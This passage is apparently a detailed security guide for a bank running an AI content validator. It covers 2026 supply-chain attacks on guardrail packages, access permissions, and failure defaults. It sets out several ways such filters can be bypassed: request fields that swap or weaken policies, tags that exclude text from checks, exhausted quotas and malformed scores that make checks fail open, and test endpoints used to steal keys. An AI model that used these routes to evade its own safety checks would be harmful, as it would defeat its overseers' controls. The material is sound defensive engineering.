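At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI on PyPI. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages in the same campaign. The attacker had added about 15 lines to one file. Whenever a program on a Linux machine loaded the package, those lines downloaded a second program from an outside server and ran it. Because the added lines did not run during installation, a security tool that monitored only installation would have missed them.

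Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises the vendor's explanation that the attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start automated jobs across the company's projects. Those jobs exposed the secrets needed to publish a release. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) reports Google's finding that the malware stole credentials and tried to spread to other packages the victim could publish.

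Researchers found the release within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. In OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the vendor told users to return to version 0.10.0 and replace every credential on affected machines. It also said it would invalidate all keys to its Hub and Snowglobe services at 2 p.m. on 13 May. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists 0.10.2 as a safe later version.

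The vendor found no evidence that user data had left through its own systems. This is limited reassurance, because the malware fetched its second program from the attacker's server and did not need to contact the vendor.

#### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, as its *v1.83.0* describes. But on 21 October 2026, the new system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

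*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key committed to a public code repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. According to a Korean developer forum's account, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (PyTorchKR, 2026), LiteLLM believed that the attacker had found developers' tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious release. An approval step gives little protection when an attacker can also steal the approver's token.

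The malware ran whenever a Python program started on the machine, even if that program did not use LiteLLM. It collected secrets including cloud credentials, saved browser passwords and the model providers' keys in the gateway's database (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). It also installed a backdoor, so removing the package did not necessarily end the attacker's access.

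### Measures and the cases they would have limited

#### Never execute submitted content

This rule would have prevented the specification-file flaw, the Hub's installation scripts and both flaws in LiteLLM's custom checks. The bank's policy should consist of data, such as categories, thresholds and lists of patterns. The program that loads it should accept only numbers, text and lists.

Some checks need code, which the bank's developers can put through the same review and release process as the rest of the validator instead of pasting it into a web form. This process is slower, and the fraud team won't want to wait a day or two while a new scam spreads. In the first hours, the team can add the scam's typical phrases to the pattern list, which needs no new code. If the product has a test endpoint that the bank doesn't use, the bank should block it at the network edge, as X41 D-Sec advised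 before a fix for LiteLLM was available.

#### Isolate custom checks

Running submitted code in a separate container is safer than relying on a better language filter such as RestrictedPython. The filter makes an escape less likely, but the code still runs inside the gateway's process, much as NeMo's custom checks run inside its server.

Suppose the fraud team writes a check for messages that mention moving savings to a "safe account", a common scam:

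1. The validator's main program sends the customer's text, and nothing else from the request, to a container that runs only the fraud team's code.
2. The container has an ordinary user account, a read-only disk and a memory limit. It holds no keys, and its only connection is to the main program.
3. The main program waits up to 200 milliseconds for an answer, which it handles as strictly as a judge's. If no answer arrives, it records the text as unchecked, stops the container and starts a new one.

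Malicious code in this check could still return false verdicts and store texts until the container restarts. To reach the keys or the other checks, it would also need a flaw in the container system or the main program. The main program must enforce the time limit from outside, because code that has escaped a filter can leave work running after it returns its answer. LiteLLM's test endpoint had a limit of about five seconds, and one attacker in Zenity's record had planned for that limit.

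Sending a check only the text also prevents it from accidentally exposing keys in the request headers. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that it could log callers' keys in readable form when a custom check returned the whole request, including those headers.

#### Run without root rights

Running LiteLLM under an ordinary account instead of root would have made it harder for an attacker using its test endpoint to alter installed programs or take over the rest of the server. LiteLLM publishes an image that runs without root, but the operator has to choose it. An ordinary account would not have protected the provider keys, because the gateway's process had to read them, and any code running inside that process could read them too.

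#### Restrict outgoing traffic

The bank's validator needs to reach very few outside addresses, perhaps only the hosted judge and the log server. A firewall that permits only those addresses would have stopped Guardrails AI 0.10.1 from downloading its second program. A list of known malicious addresses would have been much less useful, since the attacker had registered the domain only two days earlier. The malicious LiteLLM releases sent stolen data to domains that resembled LiteLLM's own. A person reading a log might mistake those domains for the real ones, but a firewall that permits only exact names would block them.

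The list has to be short to be effective. If the Trivy malware could not reach its own server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there. A build machine allowed to contact GitHub would let this traffic through. The validator doesn't need to contact GitHub in production, so the bank should build the service on one network and run it on another. Unless the validator needs it, the firewall should also block the cloud provider's internal address for issuing machine credentials, which the October malware queried.

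Restrictions on outgoing connections don't stop stolen data from leaving in a reply. In some of the attacks Zenity recorded, the attacker asked the test endpoint to return the keys as the test result, over the connection the attacker had opened.

#### Pin and verify packages

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. A stronger pin also records the file's hash (the fingerprint described earlier for verdicts), so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The bank should pin every package the validator uses, including those that other packages depend on, because some victims of the March compromise never chose LiteLLM but received it as part of another tool.

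| Malicious release in 2026 | Available for | Pin that keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 3 hours 20 minutes | Exact version |
| Trivy's redirected version labels | About 12 hours | Hash of the code |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About 40 minutes | Exact version |
| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | About 2 hours until discovery | Exact version |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes | Exact version |
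| LiteLLM 1.107.0 as a Docker image | 2 hours 34 minutes | Hash of the image |

Trivy's redirected labels and LiteLLM's Docker images both show why hashes matter. Operators who requested LiteLLM's "latest" or "main-stable" image during the October attack received the malicious one. Aqua Security found that GitHub displayed "Immutable" beside the redirected Trivy labels, and recommends relying only on the full hash.

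Pinning only postpones the problem until the next upgrade, so the bank also needs a rule for upgrades. If it waits three days before accepting any new release, it avoids every malicious new version in the table, because other people discovered each one within hours. But waiting also delays fixes, and attackers were probing for LiteLLM's flaw on the day its fix was released. When a fix is urgent, the bank can block the vulnerable feature immediately, have an engineer read the changes, and then install the new version before the three days are over.

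Signatures help in fewer cases. In March, LiteLLM's attackers appear to have uploaded their files straight to PyPI, so checking for a signature that only the official release system could make would have exposed them. In October, the official system signed the malicious release, so the signature was valid. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which leaves no long-lived key to steal. But if attackers take control of the release system again, they can still use it to sign whatever they build.

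Classifier and language-model files need the same care as software packages. A flaw in version 5.2.0 of Transformers, a popular library for loading such models, let a malicious model repository run code even when the developer had turned off the option to run it (CVE-2026-5241). The bank should download each model once, record its hash, and load the model from the bank's own storage.

#### Hold few and narrow credentials

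LiteLLM's build system gave a scanner access to publishing credentials that it didn't need. LiteLLM later split the build into separate environments, which keeps a compromised scanner away from those credentials. In the bank's design, the validator has no keys to the protected models, so malware in the validator can't steal those keys. Malware in the gateway still could, which is a reason to keep custom checks and experimental packages out of the gateway.

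The validator may still need one key, for a hosted judge. A spending limit on that key reduces the damage from theft, but a thief can use up the limit and block the validator's own calls. If the bank checks 2,000,000 texts a day and sets the limit at 3,000,000 calls, a thief needs only about 1,000,000 calls to do this. The bank should also ask the provider to accept the key only from the validator's network addresses, if the provider offers this.

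After a break-in, the bank should revoke every old credential at once, accept a short interruption, and only then issue new ones from a machine that never ran the malicious code. Aqua Security's attackers kept their access because old and new credentials were valid at the same time. Guardrails AI gave its customers until 13 May, about 44 hours after the malicious release, to replace their keys. This avoided sudden interruptions but left any stolen key usable in the meantime. The bank can act faster because it controls both ends of its internal connections.

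## Deciding who may call, configure and switch off the validator

An attacker with a valid login doesn't need a flaw in the validator's code to get around it. For example, anyone who can edit the policy can add an exception for one kind of fraud, which the validator will then allow. The bank therefore has to decide which people and programs may call, configure or switch off the validator, and how each proves its identity.

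### Six permissions

Products often bundle several of these permissions into one role, although the risks differ:

- **Submit content:** send a text and receive a verdict.
- **Choose a policy:** decide which existing policy applies to a text.
- **Edit a policy:** change its rules, categories or thresholds.
- **Exempt a request:** let texts pass that a rule would otherwise block.
- **Read detailed results:** see which rule matched, with what score, and sometimes the text itself.
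- **Manage keys:** issue and revoke the credentials that callers and staff use.

Model Armor separates some of these permissions. Google Cloud's *Service accounts* recommends the "user" role for applications and reserves the "editor" and "admin" roles for people and automation tools. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor roles and permissions*, another role controls the floor settings, which are the minimum protection for a project or a whole organisation. The user role can apply templates, Google's name for stored policies, but can't read them, so a thief with the application's credential can't simply download the policy. However, the role doesn't limit an application to one template, so an application that can submit text can also choose the policy.

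A role's name doesn't always show what its holders can do. Google Cloud describes the Model Armor admin role as having full access to all of the product's resources, but the permissions listed under it don't include the floor settings. The general "Editor" role for a Google Cloud project lets its holders create, change and delete templates, so if the bank gives its developers that role for convenience, they can all change the validator's policies.

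Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a validator called Bedrock Guardrails alongside Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* separates permission to create and edit guardrails from permission to apply them, and an administrator can limit permission to apply them to a single guardrail. AWS's example of the editing permission covers every guardrail in the account, so the bank should narrow it before using it. One operation, InvokeGuardrailChecks, doesn't refer to a stored guardrail, so administrators can't limit its permission to a particular one, according to the same document. The bank should therefore withhold that permission from its applications.

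### A permission table for the bank

In the table, "test" means a separate copy of the validator that holds only invented texts.

| | Application | Developer | Policy owner | Security analyst | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit content | Yes | Test only | Test only | Test only | No |
| Choose a policy | No | Test only | With a second person | No | No |
| Edit a policy | No | Propose only | With a second person if it weakens the policy | Approve only | No |
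| Exempt a request | No | No | One rule, up to four hours | Cancel only | No |
| Read detailed results | No | Test only | With personal details masked | Yes | Records of changes and access only |
| Manage keys | No | No | No | Revoke only | No |

The application shouldn't be allowed to choose its own policy, because it handles hostile text all day. An intruder who takes it over, or a customer who manipulates its agent, would choose the weakest policy available. The validator should look up the policy using the caller's verified identity. One policy may not suit an application with several functions. For instance, customers who report fraud quote the fraudsters' messages, which a policy written for ordinary banking questions would block. The bank can give the fraud-reporting function its own identity and policy.

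The application receives only the verdict and, if the validator has masked something, the changed text. It doesn't need scores, and anything it receives may be shown to a customer.

Developers get no rights in production because their keys end up in scripts and test files and on laptops. They can propose policy changes, since they're often the first to hear about false blocks, but their deadlines give them a reason to prefer a looser policy.

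The policy owner can't issue keys. Someone who could both set policy and issue keys could create a new caller, give it an almost empty policy and send harmful text through it, and the records would look normal. No one else in the table can issue keys either. An automated system issues them when the bank registers a new application, and the team that runs this system has no rights over the policy.

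Security analysts see more text than any other role, and they receive the alerts when somebody weakens a policy. They can't edit policies, because the same person could then weaken a rule and dismiss the alert. They can still revoke keys and cancel exemptions, since both actions reduce access and may be urgent at night. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* applies a similar separation to stored text, where the role that manages log masking can't decrypt the logs.

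Auditors need to see who changed what and who read what, but they seldom need to see what a customer wrote. An auditor who wants to test a rule can ask a developer to run the test and watch.

### Proving identity on both sides

The validator must authenticate each caller so that it can apply the right policy, count requests and keep useful records. The caller must also authenticate the validator. Otherwise, an intruder on the bank's network could alter the directory entry the gateway uses to find the validator. The gateway would then send customers' texts to the intruder's server, which would return "allow" for all of them.

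TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, can prevent this. On the public web, usually only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides do:

1. The gateway opens a connection, and the validator sends its certificate. This is a file that contains the validator's name and the signature of the bank's certificate authority, the internal service that vouches for the bank's machines.
2. The validator signs a record of the connection's opening messages with a private key that it never sends to anyone. This proves that it owns the certificate and hasn't just copied it.
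3. The gateway verifies both signatures and the expiry date, and makes sure that the name in the certificate is exactly the validator's.
4. The gateway sends its own certificate and proof. The validator verifies them and looks up the gateway's name in its list of permitted callers.
5. Only then does the gateway send the customer's text.

Comparing names matters because the same authority issues certificates to hundreds of other servers in the bank. If the gateway accepted any of those certificates, an intruder who had taken over the canteen menu server could pose as the validator.

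Developers sometimes turn off certificate verification to get a test working. Everything still appears normal and the traffic is still encrypted, but the gateway no longer checks that it is connected to the real validator. The bank's release process should reject any production configuration with verification off. When verification fails, the gateway has no verdict and must treat the text as unchecked.

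Mutual TLS is still needed with the signed verdicts described earlier. A false server couldn't sign an "allow" for a transfer, so the payment system would refuse the transfer, but the server would already have received the customer's text. The signature is also still needed with mutual TLS when a verdict passes through the application on its way to the payment system.

When the gateway sits between the application and the validator, the gateway's certificate identifies only the gateway. The gateway must therefore authenticate each application in the same way, discard any name the application wrote into the request, and pass on the name it has verified. Customers log in to the application, which should give the validator a random identifier for each customer instead of a name or account number.

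### Keys, customers and rate limits

A credential should work for one caller, one purpose and a short time. The bank can issue certificates that last 24 hours and renew them every 12. A stolen certificate then expires within a day, and if the renewal system breaks, the engineers have at least 12 hours to repair it before callers lose access.

Hosted validators often require a longer-lived key. For Model Armor, TrueFoundry advises customers to restrict an API key to that service. For production, it recommends a key file tied to a service account, which allows finer permissions and leaves a better record of use. The file still stores a long-lived secret on disk, so the bank should replace it on a schedule. The engineers create a new key, move the callers to it, wait until nobody has used the old one for a day, and then delete the old one. This overlap is suitable for routine replacement but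 not for recovery from a break-in. Every key should also be random, since attackers tried default keys against LiteLLM's test endpoint.

If the validator also serves the bank's mortgage subsidiary, it has to keep the two businesses' requests and verdicts separate. It should determine which business a request belongs to from the caller's proven identity, never from a field in the request, because a caller can write anything there. If it stores recent verdicts to avoid repeating work, it must tie each one to a single business and a single version of that business's policy. Otherwise the subsidiary could receive an "allow" that only the bank's policy permits.

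Rate limits need the same separation. If all callers share one limit, a faulty test program can use it up and leave the support assistant without verdicts. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* explains that calls under an organisation-wide policy count against the quota of the account that makes them. Model Armor's default limit applies to each project, so the bank can put its tests in a separate project.

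The support application averages 23 texts a second, so a limit of 70 leaves room for the midday peak. A test key limited to two texts a second could still send 172,800 a day, enough to work out a policy by trial and error, so it needs a daily limit too, perhaps 5,000. Customers could be limited to 30 messages an hour, which is more than almost anyone types, and five blocked messages in an hour could trigger an alert to an analyst. Someone with 100 accounts could still make 3,000 attempts an hour, so these limits only slow a determined attacker.

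### Settings that a request can override

A permission table is of little use if a caller can change the policy by adding a field to its request. Several products accept such fields:

| Product | What a request can change | What the operator has to guard |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor, built into Google's Gemini platform | The template, which overrides the project's floor settings | Creating and updating templates, and changing the floor |
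| Bedrock Guardrails, required by an access rule | Which parts of the question the guardrail examines | The access rule, and any role without it |
| Bedrock Guardrails, enforced for an account or organisation | Additional guardrails, and the parts examined if the administrator permits it | The enforcement settings and the list of excluded models |
| Microsoft Foundry | The guardrail, through a request header | The header, and every guardrail that exists |
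| NeMo Guardrails | Which stored configuration applies and which checks run; in NVIDIA's licensed version, the configuration itself | The whole guardrails section of the request |

#### Google

Google Cloud applies the Model Armor template named in a request and uses the floor settings only if the request names none. A caller can therefore replace the project's policy for a single call. Removing the Model Armor user role from an application probably doesn't stop it from naming a template, because the platform's own account needs that role, not the caller's.

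The override has a limit. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, Model Armor rejects any new or updated template that is less strict than the floor. A caller who can only name existing templates should therefore stay above the minimum, but there are several gaps:

- The comparison takes place when somebody creates or updates a template. If a developer made a lax template in March and the policy owner raised the floor in June, the March template presumably keeps its old settings until someone edits it.
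- It doesn't validate the settings for Sensitive Data Protection, the filter that finds card numbers and similar details.
- Operators can turn it off. The cloud-management company Turbot notes that people can then create templates below the floor.
- A project's own floor settings override those it inherits from the organisation, and an administrator of the project's floor can also disable the inherited ones.

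A template can also be set to record violations without blocking them. Google describes the floor in terms of detection thresholds, so the bank should test whether Model Armor rejects a template that meets those thresholds but only records violations.

The bank should therefore guard the permissions to create and update templates and to change the floor. It should also delete old templates and have its gateway itself insert the template name.

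#### Amazon

*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes one of AWS's two ways to require a guardrail. Since March 2025, administrators have been able to write an access rule that rejects model calls unless they name a particular guardrail. The rule can also specify the guardrail's version.

This leaves a gap in the check on questions. Callers can tag the parts of a text that the guardrail should examine, and it ignores the rest. AWS acknowledges in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) that a caller could leave harmful text outside the tags, although the guardrail still examines the model's whole answer. The rule also breaks some of Bedrock's agent and document-search functions, which make internal calls without a guardrail. AWS advises using a separate role, without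 the requirement, for those functions. The bank should give that role to very few programs.

AWS also publishes a broader rule for whole organisations, which requires every direct call to name a guardrail but doesn't specify which one. A developer with permission to create guardrails could satisfy it with a nearly empty one.

The second method, generally available since April 2026, automatically applies a guardrail to every model call in an account or organisation. If the request names another guardrail, both apply and the stricter setting takes precedence, so a caller can add checks but can't replace the required ones. This is safer than Google's order of precedence.

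Administrators must still decide whether to honor tags, which callers can use to exclude text. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was in preview, advises setting them to "ignore", but the sample policy directly below that advice sets them to "honor". A bank that copied the policy would still let callers exclude text. The safer option is called "Comprehensive" in the finished product's console, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. Administrators can now also exclude particular models from enforcement, which amounts to a standing exemption and should require the same approval as one.

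#### Microsoft

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, customers can override the settings of the controls for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm on questions and answers, but they can't delete those controls. Microsoft lets customers delete some controls only if they are managed customers whom it has approved for modified filtering.

This approval protects the bank against an intruder who steals an administrator's login and tries to remove a filter. It gives much less protection against an intruder who only weakens one. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation, any customer could set a filter to stop only high-severity content, and needed approval only to turn it off or make it annotate content without blocking it. Microsoft also approves the customer rather than each change, so after approval the bank needs its own controls.

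A caller can replace the guardrail assigned to a model, without editing anything, by naming another guardrail in the request's `x-policy-id` header. The replacement applies only to that call. Microsoft rejects names that don't exist, so the danger comes from forgotten test guardrails. The bank should delete those from production and have the gateway remove the header from incoming requests.

#### NeMo Guardrails

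NVIDIA's *Running Inference with Guardrails* lists a `config` field that lets callers of the company's licensed service send a configuration in the request instead of the identifier of a stored one. A caller with access to this field can write its own policy, so it effectively has permission to edit policy.

Red Hat (2026) builds its product on the open-source server, not on NVIDIA's licensed service. A caller to the open-source server names a stored configuration, according to NVIDIA's *Chat with Guardrailed Model*, but the request can also contain options that control which checks run. All checks run by default, and NVIDIA's *Generation Options* shows how to select only some. These options are useful in development for testing one check at a time, but in production they let any caller skip the check on its own question.

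The same remedy works for all four vendors. The bank's gateway should build the control fields from scratch for every request, using the caller's verified identity, and copy only the conversation from what the application sent. A filter that removes known dangerous fields is weaker, because it will miss any dangerous field a vendor adds later.

### Changing the policy

A policy edit can let through more harmful text than many software flaws do, and it leaves no malicious code to find. The bank should treat every edit as a security event and record who made it and why.

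AWS recommends that staff change guardrails only through an authorised pipeline, an automated process that applies changes from stored files. The pipeline keeps every version of the policy, and each signed verdict contains the version number, so an analyst can later establish which rules applied to a disputed transfer. Bedrock's numbered versions serve the same purpose because they cannot be changed after they are created.

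The pipeline can automatically detect some changes that weaken the validator, such as a looser threshold, a missing category or a switch from blocking to recording. It can't determine whether new instructions for a language-model judge are weaker than the old ones, so it should treat any change of wording as a possible weakening. An alert that covers only the policy file would miss changes to settings elsewhere. In Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for example, one field on the gateway determines whether Bedrock's validator examines questions, answers or both, and the default is questions only.

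A second person should have to approve every change that weakens the validator. This protects against mistakes and one stolen account, but not against two stolen accounts, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed. The bank should require each approver to confirm with a physical security key, which malware can't copy from a laptop.

Cloud administrators can bypass the pipeline and change settings directly, so alerts should come from the cloud provider's own record of changes and go to the analysts. Automated tools can help find gaps. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, for instance, flags permissions that let someone call a Bedrock model without a guardrail. A monitoring tool needs only read access to send alerts, but one that also repairs settings needs permission to change them. Turbot lists the permission to update floor settings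 among those its Model Armor control uses, so an attacker who took over such a tool could weaken those settings.

#### Correcting false blocks quickly

A bad rule continues to do harm while its correction awaits approval. Suppose the fraud team adds the phrase "safe account" to the blocked patterns, and the rule wrongly stops one text in 5,000, or 400 a day. Some come from customers asking whether a caller who wants them to move their savings to a "safe account" is a fraudster. If it takes three hours to find a second approver at night, about 50 messages go unanswered, and a few of those customers may lose their savings.

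The bank can allow two faster corrections. Within 24 hours of a change, one policy owner may restore the previous version, because that version has already been in use. If the bank needs other rules in the new version, the policy owner can instead suspend the faulty rule for one application for up to four hours. The validator still runs the suspended rule and records what it would have blocked. Both actions alert an analyst immediately, and extending the suspension requires a second person, so an attacker with one stolen account can't keep renewing it.

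This carries a real risk. In four hours the validator handles about 333,000 texts, of which about 333 are harmful, and an attacker who knew about the suspension would send more. Only texts that no other rule catches would get through. The risk is worth taking for most rules, but suspending a rule that guards payments or the disclosure of account details should always require two people, because a single text can do lasting damage there.

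One person may tighten a policy in an emergency, but a faulty restriction can stop the whole service. AWS warns that one incorrect guardrail identifier in an organisation-wide policy makes every Bedrock call in the affected accounts fail, and recommends starting with a few accounts. The bank could first apply a new restriction to 5% of its traffic, about 70 texts a minute, which is enough to show within a minute or two if a rule is blocking everything.

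Permissions also need regular review, because people change jobs and keep their old rights. AWS recommends periodic reviews but cautions that an unused permission may exist for emergencies. The analyst's right to revoke keys, for example, could go unused for a year and still be essential during a break-in. Every quarter, the auditor should compare the actual permissions with the table and ask about each difference before anyone removes a permission.

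## Choosing what happens when the validator fails

A validator sometimes fails even when nobody attacks it, for example because a server restarts, a judge takes too long, or somebody mistypes a setting. The text is then unchecked, and the enforcement point must either forward it (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). Vendors often make this choice in their default settings, before the operator has thought about it.

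### Allowed, blocked and unchecked

A text is allowed when every check that the policy requires has run and none has found a violation. It is blocked when a check has found one. If a required check didn't finish, and no other check found a violation, the text is unchecked. Many programs have room for only two of these states. A developer might write the enforcement rule like this:

```
if verdict == "block":
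    stop the text
else:
    forward the text
```

A program that forwards text unless the verdict is "block" passes every test in which the validator returns a verdict. When the validator crashes, the verdict is empty, so the program forwards the text. It fails open, although nobody chose that. If it forwarded text only when the verdict was "allow", it would fail closed. OWASP, which publishes a widely used list of web security risks, added a category for mishandled errors in 2025. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* lists failing open among the faults in that category.

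OpenAI's guardrails library has the same weakness in its default mode. Each check returns a field called `tripwire_triggered`, which is true if the check found a violation. If the check can't run, the library returns false, as it would for a harmless text. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" mode, although security engineers normally use that term for a system that refuses when in doubt. A stricter setting raises an error when a check can't run. The library described in Mend's *Error handling* also continues by default, but it sets a separate field, `execution_failed`, so an application that reads this field can recognise an unchecked text.

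Model Armor returns one field to direct callers showing whether any filter matched, and another showing whether all, some or none of the filters ran. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the second is independent of the first, so a caller that checks only for "no match found" may forward a text that no filter examined. The bank's code should require both "no match found" and "success". This will stop some texts because a minor filter failed. If that happens often, the bank can read each filter's result and decide which filters each application can do without.

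### How checks fail

#### Timeouts and server errors

When Google's Gemini platform calls Model Armor directly, it skips the check and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error, or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened questions and answers. The application receives an ordinary answer whether the check passed or was skipped. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* therefore warns that an answer without a block signal doesn't prove that screening ran, and advises operators to track skipped checks in the logs.

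Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, also delivers the answer if its filter is down or too slow. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the application still receives HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, but the `content_filter_results` field contains an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that error.

Checking the documented field for an error may not be enough. In a log from January 2025, which a developer posted on a Microsoft forum (Microsoft Tech Community's *content filter*), an unfiltered answer arrived with the normal finish reason, "stop". The error was in a field called `content_filter_result`, without the final "s", while the documented field was present but empty. Code that followed Microsoft's advice exactly would have treated the answer as checked. It's unclear from one log how common this was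 or whether it still happens. The bank could protect itself by requiring a result for every category it relies on, but Microsoft's example of a clean answer contains no filter results, so its engineers would first need to confirm that their version of the service returns them.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, lets operators of its AI gateway set each category of harm to block, flag or ignore. These settings also determine what happens when the evaluating model doesn't respond. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the gateway blocks the request if at least one category is set to block. If none is set to block but some are set to flag, the request proceeds unevaluated. This is reasonable, since a flagged request would have gone through anyway, but it leaves a gap in the records.

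A partial failure can be harder to notice than a complete one because most checks still work. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported that unsafe-topic detection in another of the company's products failed intermittently on 27 October 2026. Its updates don't mention whether the affected requests went through, which a customer would need to know to estimate the damage.

LiteLLM's connector for Model Armor blocks on errors by default (`fail_on_error: true`). LiteLLM applies the same setting to the results of agents' tools, and counts a result too large to scan fully as an error. For validators that an operator builds or buys elsewhere, LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes a second setting, which covers only validators that the gateway can't reach in time and also blocks by default. LiteLLM calls switching off `fail_on_error` "a complete bypass on failure"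 and records every bypass at its most severe log level.

#### Exhausted quotas and rejected keys

Google's platform skips some failed checks, but in blocking mode it still reports configuration errors, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota. The bank's average load exceeds Model Armor's default quota, so the bank would discover the problem on the first day.

Other connectors treat these errors as outages. The security company NeuralTrust warns that the `fail_open` setting in its LiteLLM connector applies to every unsuccessful reply, including those for a rejected key, a missing permission and too many requests. With this setting on, an expired key turns off checking until somebody replaces it, and anyone who can use up the quota can turn off checking for everyone else. Palo Alto Networks' connector does a better job of separating outages from configuration errors. According to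 LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, the operator can choose what happens when the service is unavailable, but the connector always blocks on configuration errors.

#### Malformed verdicts

A validator may return something that isn't a verdict. Cygnal, a validator from the security company Gray Swan, returns a score from 0 to 1, and LiteLLM blocks text that scores at or above a threshold such as 0.5. A faulty reply might instead contain NaN ("not a number"), which programming languages use for the result of an undefined calculation. In most languages, testing whether NaN is at least 0.5 gives false, so a program that doesn't check for NaN would treat the text as harmless.

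LiteLLM guards against this by accepting only a number from 0 to 1 in a reply that reports no error. It treats missing scores, text, NaN and out-of-range values as failed checks. But LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* lists the opposite default for this connector from Model Armor's, so when a check fails, the gateway still forwards the unchecked text.

#### Wrong settings

A wrong setting can make a validator fail for longer than a server outage would, because it may go unnoticed for months. For example, if a developer misspells the name of the judge model when configuring OpenAI's library, every check that uses the model fails to run, and in the default mode every text passes them.

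Some settings have no effect. Microsoft lets operators add a groundedness check, which tests whether an answer agrees with its source documents, to a guardrail and then assign that guardrail to an agent. The check doesn't run for the agent because agents don't yet support it, but it still runs for models that use the same guardrail.

Several layers may each have their own default. Fiddler, which sells monitoring for AI systems, has one setting for when the gateway can't reach the validator and another for when a check fails inside the validator. By default, the first blocks and the second lets text through. An operator who sees only `fail_closed` in the gateway's configuration could think it covers both failures.

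The outcome also depends on the region to which Google's platform sends the request. If the region has Model Armor but not the bank's template, the request fails. If the region has no Model Armor, the request continues unchecked.

| Product or connector | Default when a check can't finish |
|---|---|
| Model Armor, built into Google's Gemini platform | Continues, except for configuration errors in blocking mode |
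| Model Armor, through LiteLLM | Blocks |
| Model Armor, through TrueFoundry | Continues |
| Azure's filter on answers | Delivers the answer with an error in the result |
| Cloudflare's AI gateway | Blocks if any category is set to block |
| Gray Swan Cygnal, through LiteLLM | Continues |
| Palo Alto Networks, through LiteLLM | Blocks |
| OpenAI's guardrails library | Continues |

The gateway that calls Model Armor therefore determines what happens when Model Armor fails. A bank that moved from LiteLLM to TrueFoundry and kept the same template would go from failing closed to failing open unless it changed TrueFoundry's default, "enforce_but_ignore_on_error". TrueFoundry says that ignoring errors keeps an application running when its validator is down, and recommends the stricter mode for customers who need strict compliance.

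### What each choice costs the bank

Suppose the validator is available 99.9% of the time. Of the bank's 2,000,000 texts a day, 2,000 get no verdict. If failures happen at random, about 2 of those texts are harmful. The bank lets them through if it fails open, while failing closed stops them but also refuses about 1,998 harmless texts.

Refusals also add to the application's own downtime. If the support application is available 99.95% of the time and now needs the validator as well, customers can use it only when both work:

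0.9995 × 0.999 = 0.9985, or 99.85%

In a 30-day month, which has 43,200 minutes, downtime rises from 22 minutes to 65. Multiplying the availabilities assumes that the AI system and the validator fail independently. If they share a data centre and tend to fail together, total downtime is lower.

Brief, scattered failures disrupt agents more than chatbots. A task with five tool calls needs 12 checks: one for the question, one for each call, one for each result, and one for the final reply. The chance that at least one of the 12 fails is 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%, so a bank that fails closed would interrupt roughly one task in 84.

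Running a second copy of the validator makes an outage less likely, but operators still have to choose what happens during one. If two copies with 99.9% availability failed independently, both would be down at once for less than three seconds a month. But the copies run the same code and load the same policy, so one bad change can stop both.

Google had such a failure on 12 June 2025 in Service Control, the component that checks requests to its cloud against quotas and other policies. Google attributed it to a new feature that lacked appropriate error handling (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google had introduced the feature region by region, but the faulty code never ran during that rollout because only a particular policy change could trigger it. When that change came, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace received errors. Google's plans for Service Control, reproduced by the ticketing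 company Ventrata, include rebuilding it to fail open. Some customers also lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud, so the bank should monitor its validator from somewhere that doesn't depend on the validator's cloud provider.

Cloudflare adopted a more gradual rule after a faulty update to its bot-detection classifier caused a global outage in November 2025. If a service can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old configuration, the service fails open or closed, depending on which would do less harm, and Cloudflare chose open for bot detection.

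The bank should copy the first step, so a validator that can't load this morning's policy should continue with yesterday's and alert the policy owner. The old policy will lack any rule added since, so the bank needs an age limit, perhaps 24 hours. Failing open is harder to copy, because an unchecked text may disclose an account, while a request that skips a quota check usually just uses a little of the provider's computing time.

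### Failures that an attacker causes or awaits

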